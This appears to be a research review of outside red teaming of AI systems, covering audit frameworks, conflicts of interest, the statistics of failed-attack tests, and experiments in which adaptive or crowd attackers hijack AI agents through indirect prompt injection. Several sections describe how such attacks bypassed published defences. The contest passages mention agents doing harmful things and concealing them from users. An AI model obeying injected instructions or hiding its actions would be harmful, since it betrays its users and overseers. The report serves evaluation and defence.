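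The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall is not due to the difficulty of the task. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, the kind of search that open-ended red teaming is supposed to provide. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

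These grades are for companies' written frameworks, and a company may test its models more thoroughly than its framework suggests or ignore the framework altogether. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and that the scoring involves judgement. The low scores still matter because outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a promise to do what it considers "appropriate".

California's law may even encourage vague promises, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. What counts as a violation was still unclear when Stelling and colleagues wrote, but a company that commits to ten days of outside testing could be fined for allowing seven, while one that says only that it "may consider" outside testing faces little risk.

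### What developers disclose about tests

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model and how they tested it. Many cards mention outside testers, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they often do so only in general terms and leave out the methods. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently refers to outside assessment without naming the assessors. Testers sometimes supply missing details by publishing their own accounts of particular tests, as Irregular and the nonprofit evaluator METR have done.

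*Frontier AI Auditing* describes the field as of December 2025, drawing on published work and its authors' experience. It finds that outside assessors who receive non-public information concentrate on what a model can do and, increasingly, on how it tends to behave. They usually cover biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons, hacking and deception. They seldom see a company's internal decision-making, its monitoring for abuse, or the AI systems its own staff use.

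Hardly any outside tests check whether a company's abuse monitoring would notice someone who splits the planning of a crime into harmless-looking requests and sends them from several accounts. The model could answer each request reasonably, so a test of the model alone wouldn't reveal a problem.

Penetration tests and certifications of ordinary company security are mature, and some leading AI developers use outside auditors for them. Outside scrutiny of AI-specific protections, such as defenses against theft of model weights, is much less developed. A company could therefore truthfully report that outsiders have audited its security and tested its model, even though no outsider has seriously tried to steal the weights.

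Naming the tester and the number of days can still make testing look more thorough than it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results, and that providers sometimes substitute a weaker model without notice when their service is overloaded. Some evaluators face such tight limits on requests that they can't finish their tests. A system card that gives only the test dates would not show any of these problems.

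In a few assessments, outsiders have checked the company's reasoning as well as the model. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, including the company's methods and evidence. In another case, METR read the full version of a safety document and could then say publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable. OpenAI let outsiders criticise drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders in such cases still depend heavily on what the company chooses to show them.

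### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that some uses of AI red teaming come close to security theatre, meaning visible precautions that reassure people without doing much to protect them. They examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises. AI companies ran five of the exercises on their own models, and the sixth was the public competition at DEF CON.

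The exercises varied widely in length. In two of them, experts worked for six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers and members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. With so little time, some kept producing whichever kind of harmful output was easiest, and harder attacks may have gone untested.

The companies published examples of what the testers had found for only half of the six exercises, and they gave no full account of the cost for any of them. Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a developer had fixed the problems.

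Every exercise found problems, yet none led the developer to cancel a release. This is only weak evidence that the testing was just for show, because a developer who can fix a flaw has no need to cancel. A more serious problem is that an internal team may never recommend stopping a release because its employer wants to go ahead. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend it, but they usually can't force the developer to stop.

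Two thirds of the 104 research papers dealt only with outputs whose harm is disputed, such as hate speech or violent images. Just 19 dealt only with failures that nobody would defend, such as leaking private information. A company worried about criminals needs more research on the second kind of failure.

Feffer and colleagues' charge of "security theater" applies only to the use of a vaguely described red-teaming exercise to answer every concern about safety. They accept that companies may do good work in private, and they report that red teaming in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The six exercises they examined predate 2024, so they are poor evidence of how leading developers test now.

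CSET (2025), summarising a workshop on AI testing, observes that people hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe, when red teaming only tries to measure the problem. It suggests testing a model with and without its safeguards to show how much they contribute. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "performative" unless the organisation tracks and prioritises the findings, fixes them and checks the fixes, as happened in the bank's engagement.

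The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers that commission these tests, gives three reasons to bring in outsiders. They can check the developer's own work, for instance by rerunning a test in which the model fell just short of a danger threshold. They can use their own methods to find problems that the developer's tests would miss. They can also supply knowledge the developer lacks, such as expertise in dangerous viruses.

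On adversarial testing, the Forum reports that training a model to refuse harmful requests often changes it only superficially, so determined attackers can still reach the harmful abilities. Safeguards that block direct requests may fail against indirect ones. Testing that revealed these weaknesses before release would be worth paying for.

The Forum acknowledges that results depend heavily on the testers' skill, that even expert teams may miss new kinds of attack, and that the most dangerous attacks may come to light only after release. It also acknowledges that reviewers who work from documents see how safeguards are meant to operate, but not how they perform under stress. These admissions make its defence of outside testing more credible. But its guidance describes what members do or are considering, and sets no requirements for them. The guidance rebuts the view that outside testing is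 useless, which Feffer and colleagues don't hold, and leaves their complaint about vague public claims mostly unanswered.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and other evaluators, says red teaming often isn't rigorous in practice. It proposes four levels of assurance. The best current assessments reach only the first, and the top two aren't yet feasible. Evaluators would gain work if audits became common, so they have an interest in saying that more are needed. Their description of the present gaps is easier to trust because it reflects badly on their own work.

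### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

A developer usually chooses its outside testers and often pays them. The two sides negotiate a confidential contract that sets the scope of the testing, the testers' access and what they may publish, so the public rarely learns the terms. Even testers who take no money from the developer may need its goodwill to get early access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this could make them soften their conclusions.

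Its main cautionary example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. Enron was paying the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditors had a large client to lose and sometimes had to judge work that their own firm had helped design. A testing firm that also sells repairs, or that helped build the safeguards it tests, would face a similar conflict.

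How much payment distorts test results probably depends on who will read them. A bank that pays for testing wants to know about its flaws, and a firm that found nothing in ten days would look like poor value, so if anything the firm has a reason to exaggerate. Testers know that a developer who plans to quote the results in a system card would rather hear good news.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who controls publication |
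|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract | The owner | The owner | Usually the contract |
| Evaluator with charitable funding | Donors | The developer, if the evaluator needs special access | The access agreement |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The developer agrees to take part | The institute, within the terms of its agreement |
| Researcher using the public product | The researcher or a funder | Nobody | The researcher, who may face legal risks |

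*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people be required to wait before moving between an AI company and a firm that audits it. It also suggests standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. Insurers could pay for audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk, or a regulator could pay from a common fund. The paper recommends research into these payment models, because there's little evidence yet on which works best.

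Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The company's AI red team has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents for work on subjects including how attackers can manipulate AI systems and how AI can help defenders. The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft sets no required results or product goals.

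At least two of the gifts were for $25,000. One supports Emily Tseng's work at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026), and the other went to NYU's Alignment Research Group (NYU, 2026). If all 18 laboratories got the same amount, the total would be $450,000. A single gift might fund a researcher for part of a year, but not a long campaign of attacks on a frontier model.

A gift leaves researchers freer than a paid contract would to choose their questions and publish unwelcome findings. Microsoft still has some influence, because it picked the recipients and they may hope for further gifts. The laboratories don't have to report to Microsoft on any particular product, and an unrestricted gift doesn't by itself give them access to an unreleased model, so membership of EXTRA isn't evidence that anyone has tested Microsoft's systems.

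EXTRA's second part is closer to ordinary outside testing. Microsoft is building a network of specialists who can join its red-teaming work directly and who know languages, regions or types of attack that its own staff don't. Microsoft calls outside expertise "essential" in many cases. Its announcement doesn't give the specialists' pay, access or publication rights, so readers can't judge how independent they will be.

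### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Some useful tests work badly when the developer knows who the testers are. To find out whether a developer notices abuse spread across several accounts, researchers need to look like ordinary customers. If the developer gives them special accounts, it may exempt them from the monitoring they want to test. But researchers who behave like abusers on ordinary accounts may break the terms of use, and risk losing access or facing legal action.

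*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours, which are promises or laws that protect people who test in good faith. The protection would apply only to those who follow established good practice, so someone who stole customer data couldn't avoid liability by claiming to be a researcher. A developer can offer some of this protection on its own by promising not to sue or ban researchers who follow its rules, but it can't promise that prosecutors won't charge them.

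*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes both legal protection and shared reporting of flaws. Different companies' models often have similar weaknesses, so a jailbreak reported to only one developer may still work on the others' models. But a report sent to twenty companies is more likely to leak than a report sent to one, and some jailbreaks have no quick fix.

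## What a limited number of attacks can prove

When the bank's tester returned to check the repair, the doctored receipt failed in all twenty attempts. The true success rate could still be above zero. An attack that works one time in ten would fail twenty times in a row about 12% of the time. The bank can accept this uncertainty because the refund service now makes its own check. An owner without a second safeguard would want to know how high the true rate could be.

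### No successes in n attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and n the number of attempts. If every attempt has the same chance and none affects another, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and

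p ≈ 3/n

If none of n attacks succeeds, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of about 3/n. If the real rate were any higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. After 300 failed attacks the bound is 3/300, so a success rate of 1% is still possible. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming operations with no deaths or complications. They give it for samples of more than 30, so the bank's twenty attempts need the exact equation, which gives a bound of 14%.

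It is a mistake to treat the upper bound as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such bounds in later calculations to be cautious may backfire. Suppose one part of a system withstands 30 attacks and another withstands 3,000. Their upper bounds are about 10% and 0.1%, so an owner who ranked repairs by upper bound would spend more on the first part only because testers had attacked it less.

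Adding bounds together also exaggerates the risk, which *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* calls compounded pessimism. If the chat window and the upload route each withstand 300 attacks, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1% for each, and the two bounds add up to 2%. But if both rates really were 1%, all 600 attacks would fail in only about one in 400 such tests.

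### Repeated attempts

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per try, an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at least once about 63% of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. The table shows the highest success rate consistent with each test that had no successful attacks, and what a persistent attacker could do at that rate.

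| Failed attempts in the test | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate | Chance in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

Owners can also reduce k, for example by limiting uploads or closing accounts that keep sending suspicious documents. That may be easier than making the model ten times more resistant.

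Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repeating requests to five small open models, using 313 harmful requests and no jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. An AI grader judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one answer in a thousand, nearly every request would appear to have produced a harmful answer in 10,000 tries. Its error rate can't have been that high for every model, though, since the figure for Olmo 3 7B was only 18%.

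A success rate is hard to interpret unless the report gives the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 tries at each request, and another scored 31% with one try. A method with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the scores don't show which method is better.

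The same paper tested whether sophisticated jailbreaks beat simply asking again. Sending each plain request to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with a high randomness setting, produced at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% with about the same number of tries. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little. Anyone selling a sophisticated attack should have to show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

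### Errors in grading

When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how many patients took part and for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In a test of an AI system, that thoroughness depends largely on the grader.

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts, of which 10 succeed. Their grader catches 90% of real successes, so it flags 9 of the 10. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 failures, which adds about 20. The testers would report about 29 successes, or 2.9%, when the true rate is 1% and only 9 of the 29 are real. False alarms outnumber real successes because failures are so much more common, and their share of the flagged attempts grows as the defences improve.

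In general, let a be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the grader catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Then

reported rate = s × a + f × (1 − a)

Anyone who knows s and f can calculate the true rate as a = (reported rate − f) / (s − f). This gives the correct 1% in the example, but it requires very accurate error rates. If the testers believed that f was 2.5% instead of 2%, they would get 0.4%, and at 3% they would get an impossible negative number. Having a person read all 29 flagged answers is more reliable, although it won't find the success that the grader missed. Misses also weaken the rule of three, because the bound becomes about 3/(s × n). If the grader catches only half of the successes, 300 clean attempts give a bound of 2% instead of 1%.

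A comparison of two systems can be unfair even if the same grader scores both. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the grader is 80% accurate on both. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The paper also cites a real case in which graders often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

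Sometimes the test questions are flawed. One well-known set of supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. The same paper found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities, so a model that answers the other nine may be doing nothing wrong.

### Attempts that resemble one another

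The calculations so far treat the attempts as independent, but they rarely are. Three hundred attempts may consist of ten ideas, each tried thirty times. If each idea either always works or never does, the repeats add nothing, and the testers have in effect run only ten trials. The exact upper bound for ten trials is 26%, so a quarter of similar ideas might still work.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, with no attempt to evade safeguards. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Testers with 300 attempts therefore usually learn more from many different attacks than from one attack repeated, though they still need some repeats to catch attacks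 that work only occasionally. CSET points out that a single success rate hides the variation between prompts, which the owner can see only in the full log.

When the chance of success differs between attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pk), where p1 is the chance for the first attempt, p2 for the second, and so on. A few unusually effective attempts can account for most of the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, first estimate the chance that each test query gets a harmful answer, even if the model refuses nearly every time. They then take the ten queries with the highest chances and plot −ln(−ln p), where p is a query's chance, against the logarithm of how rare a query that dangerous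 is. The points fall roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extend to estimate the chance for the worst query in, say, 100,000.

One method used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful warnings, though a developer deciding whether to release a model might want more precise ones. Across a wider range of tests, the method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time.

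Angell and colleagues reach rare failures by another route, called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal calculations to make an unsafe version, and collect its harmful answers. Each harmful answer then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

weight = P(answer) / Q(answer)

Each harmful answer from the unsafe model gets a weight of P/Q, where P is its probability under the original model and Q is its probability under the unsafe one. The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of answers, estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers. With this method, 500 answers could be enough to estimate rates of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary attacks that all failed would only give an upper bound of 0.6%. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which is a practical argument for giving testers deeper access.

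Neither method accounts for attackers choosing their attempts. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and they say that real adversaries may adapt. From a random sample of customers' letters, the bank could estimate how often an innocent letter confuses the assistant. It would learn very little about the risk from a thief, who looks for one letter that works and then uploads it repeatedly. Three hundred failed attempts by skilled people who were trying hard are much better evidence of that risk, but there is no formula for converting their skill into a percentage.

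### Weaknesses that both testers missed

An attack success rate covers only the attacks that testers tried. The system's owner can estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered by having two firms test the system separately and comparing the weaknesses they find.

Suppose firm A finds 20 weaknesses, firm B finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. Firm A found a third of B's weaknesses. If B's list is a fair sample of everything there is to find, A's 20 must be about a third of the total, which makes 60. With n1 and n2 for the two firms' counts, m for the overlap and N for the total,

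N ≈ n1 × n2 / m = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the firms have found 30 different weaknesses, so about 30 remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many frogs live in a pond. They mark the frogs in one catch, then count the marked frogs in the next.

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposes trying this method on software with three or more independent penetration tests. He also gives a correction for small samples, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which lowers the estimate here to 55. A single judgement about which findings match can change the estimate by more than this correction does. If the bank decides that one of the five shared findings is two different weaknesses, the overlap falls to 4 and the uncorrected estimate rises to 75.

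The method's main flaw is that it underestimates the total when some weaknesses are much easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 20 easy weaknesses, each of which a firm has a 90% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones with a 5% chance. Each of the two firms finds about 22, and about 16 of these are the same, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of 30. The firms have found 28 between them, so the owner would think two remained when the real number is 72.

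An AI tool's results can differ widely between types of vulnerability. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk compared an AI code reviewer's findings with those of its own scanner. The AI matched all of the scanner's findings of SQL injection but none of its findings of insecure connections.

Firms that use the same tools will also tend to find the same things, which lowers the estimate further. This may become more common as testing firms start using the same few AI models. Dividing the work makes the estimate too high, because a firm that tests only uploads will share few findings with one that tests only the chat window.

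*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for differences in bug difficulty, tester skill, or both. These versions are of limited help when there are few testers. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* checked several versions against real inspections and found that none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Their estimates were also substantially too low. An owner with two reports should therefore treat 60 as a rough minimum, unless the firms divided the work.

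*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions planting flaws as another option. If an owner secretly adds ten flaws and the testers find six, the testers probably find around 60% of similar flaws. It is difficult, though, to make the planted flaws as hard to find as the real ones.

A system may also have no meaningful total number of vulnerabilities to estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) finds little support for the idea that undiscovered vulnerabilities are few enough to find and remove one by one. It recommends spreading patches quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks. A total seems even less meaningful for a language model, because nobody can say whether different wordings of a jailbreak count as one weakness or many.

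### What coverage means

Test reports often use "coverage" to mean how much of a system the testers examined, but the figure depends on what they count. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by how many of six threat categories its attacks triggered. One success in each category would count as full coverage, however many other weaknesses remained.

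*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* uses "coverage" to mean a view of everything that could go wrong, which is closer to what most readers would assume. It also lists criticisms of in-house teams' coverage: they may know too much about the system, rely on the developer's categories of harm, and have members who are too similar. This kind of coverage can't be stated as a percentage because nobody has a complete list of possible harms.

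*STADS* (2018) borrows a more modest measure from ecology, the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. A standard estimate is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of attempts. If 1,000 attempts produce twelve kinds of failure that each appear only once, the next attempt has about a 1.2% chance of revealing a new kind. This estimate helps an owner decide whether to pay for another week of the same testing.

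Failed attacks don't show how often the kinds of attack that testers never try would succeed. The bank's scope left out the help articles that its assistant searches, so the testers made no attacks through them, and the success rate of such attacks could be anything up to 100%. Another 10,000 failed attacks through the chat window wouldn't narrow that range.

### When results expire

All these figures describe one version of a system. If the developer updates the model, the testers have made no attempts on the new version, and the bank has to judge how similar the two are. *Vulnerability Forecasting* makes the same point about estimates of undiscovered flaws, which apply to fixed code and may lose their value if programmers are quickly adding new flaws. When two firms' lists are being compared, the system should stay the same until both firms finish, but the first firm may find a flaw that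 the owner needs to repair at once.

Changing a setting can make a system more vulnerable to repeated attempts, and an owner who reruns only a single-try test can miss this. In experiments for *Comparison requires valid measurement*, increasing randomness barely affected the average success rate of a single try, which stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose, because more requests went from having almost no chance of success to having a small one.

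Rerunning old attacks after each update, as the bank does, shows whether those attacks still work, but it doesn't test for new weaknesses that the update introduced. Results also lose value even when the system stays the same, because attackers learn new techniques, such as a jailbreak published in June that a test in March didn't include.

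## Controlled experiments on how much testers find

The bank's testers found the refund flaw on their fourth day. Nobody knows what a different team, or the same team with a month to test, would have found, because the bank ran the engagement only once. Researchers can study such questions by repeatedly attacking one system and changing only the attacks, the attackers or the defence. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 that developers have since replaced, so the success rates are out of date. The differences between ways of testing are more likely to hold for current models.

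### New attacks against an existing test

A US government experiment shows how much a result can depend on who wrote the attacks. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as email. The agent ran on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.

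The researchers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces built at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, and an attacker places instructions for a different task in an email, file or web page (an indirect prompt injection). The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI staff and red teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model, the strongest of which worked 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and measured them on tasks they had held back, so the attacks couldn't succeed just by fitting the practice examples. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, including a simulated bank, although the testers hadn't written them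 for those.

The model had not changed between the two measurements. It also resisted the older attacks much better than the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so Anthropic had made progress, but only against attacks people already knew about.

CAISI then tested how repeated tries affected the success rate on five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one try and 80% with 25. If every try had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have stayed hard despite repetition. Results also varied widely between tasks, so the average alone would not show an owner which weakness to fix first. The agent often ran a malicious program, which can give an attacker control of the user's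 computer, but it seldom completed the theft of files.

CAISI tested one model in a simulated office, and the attackers were government specialists. It had no comparison group of less experienced testers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the specialists' skill from the effect of writing attacks for a specific target.

### Defences that had passed their own tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of these defences let almost no attacks through in the tests their inventors reported, but those tests usually used a fixed list of old attacks or an automatic attack that took no account of how the defence worked.

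Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, who change the attack in response to the defence. Their programs propose an attack, try it, score the result and use the score to choose the next attempt. One program has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. Another trains the attacking model on the scores its attacks received. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work, and checked the successes by hand in case an attack had only fooled the grader.

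| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt stresses the user's real request or tells the model to refuse harmful ones | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | About 95% or more |
| The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
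| The system makes a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different attacks and different test tasks for different defences. PIGuard looks the strongest, but it also interfered with legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

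The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show most clearly how misleading a fixed test can be. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on this model, even without an added defence. An owner who added any of the defences and ran that attack would have seen a perfect score and might have credited the defence. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model, and in 47% to 81% with one of seven defences in place. Those differences are uncertain because the search's results vary considerably between runs.

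MELON's results also show the value of telling testers how a defence works. Against one model, the search program succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with its full design. Keeping the design secret therefore gave the defender only a little protection. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers details of every defence, which supports the bank's decision to let its testers read the assistant's settings.

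Some system designs can block many prompt injection attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any outside text, because a hidden instruction arrives too late to change the plan and the attack would have failed in most of the scenarios. Such systems can do fewer kinds of task. For example, they can't follow the steps in a customer's letter, because they have to plan before reading it. The bank's new refund check offers a related kind of protection, since it works regardless of how an attack has changed the model's behaviour. The twelve defences, by contrast, all rely on the model or a detector recognising an attack, or on the attack leaving a detectable sign.

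### Human and automated testers

The same researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. In 29 of its scenarios, people attacked the same combination of task, model and defence as the search program. The program had up to 800 tries per scenario and succeeded in 69% of scenarios. In each of the 29, at least one person succeeded.

The crowd had an advantage because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, while the program had only one run. Nasr and colleagues think the program would have done much better with several independent runs. The results are closer when the program is compared with individuals. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Even this comparison is rough, because participants worked harder on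 some scenarios than on others.

In these scenarios, the program did about as well as a strong individual, and the crowd as a whole did better than either. The crowd's 100% figure is of little use to a company choosing between one consultant and one automated tool.

Success rates per attempt are even less useful for comparing people with programs. The competition gave more points for shorter attacks, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, many of which probably failed. Beginners also submitted many poor attempts. People attacking Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9.3% of their submissions when it had no defence and in 23.8% when the PromptGuard detector was protecting it. The higher rate more likely reflects different attackers or more practice than any help from the detector.

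Automated attackers have improved since then. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, against the best-defended systems. Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, has used the open-source tool HackAgent to have one model attack Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacking models of 2025 were much weaker than today's, so a new comparison could well find that the program does better. Until someone runs one on current models, the 2025 result is a poor reason to prefer either people or programs.

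### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs the largest public contests of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* and a later paper on indirect prompt injection describe two of them.

| | Agent challenge, March to April 2025 | Indirect injection contest, published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
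| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a rule it had been given | Usually, the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user concealed this |

In the first contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants attacked anonymous agents that used simulated tools. One agent was a shopping assistant, and another could open medical records. AI graders judged the submissions, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants succeeded against every model and elicited every type of forbidden behaviour.

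Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Owners who test only the chat window are therefore likely to miss the more successful type of attack. The paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. The rates probably differ because the paper counts successes per user session, which can contain many attempts.

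Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. Models failed on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten. Because the attacks had already worked on at least one model, the test is better evidence of how far known attacks transfer between models than of how quickly a newcomer would find one.

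*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second contest, in which participants succeeded in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate in the earlier contest was 3.4%, but the models, scenarios and definition of success were all different, so comparing the two rates can't show whether agents became safer. Comparing models within the second contest is more useful. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models were attacked by 130 to 160 people each, so uneven attention probably doesn't explain the gap.

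The targets in both contests included sponsors' models, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the second paper. Hiding the models' names protects against bias in the attacks, but not in the choice of scenarios or of what to publish. The paper does report successful attacks on every sponsor's models.

The most useful finding for anyone buying a test comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an easier target, never worked on Opus. Attacks collected from weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

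The number of successes on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the contest, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. But not every success exposed a new weakness. One person made 63 successful attacks with nearly identical wording, which pretended that the agent was inside a simulation. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A contest's result can depend heavily on whether a few very good people enter.

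CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests are particularly valuable for models that already resist known attacks, because a fixed test can no longer tell them apart. But keeping enough skilled people interested is becoming harder. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the most successful participant on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent now takes more technical knowledge, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

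Gray Swan relaunched the platform on 20 October 2026 with beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing work for the best participants. The new rules require a person to be in charge of each agent under test, and ban anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. The relaunch opened with a $300,000 indirect prompt injection contest, Gray Swan's largest so far, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

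The public contests use models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements. These changes make it hard to compare the new contest with the old ones. If success rates fall, the models may have improved, or the people who could have broken them may have stopped taking part.

### How long an expert needs

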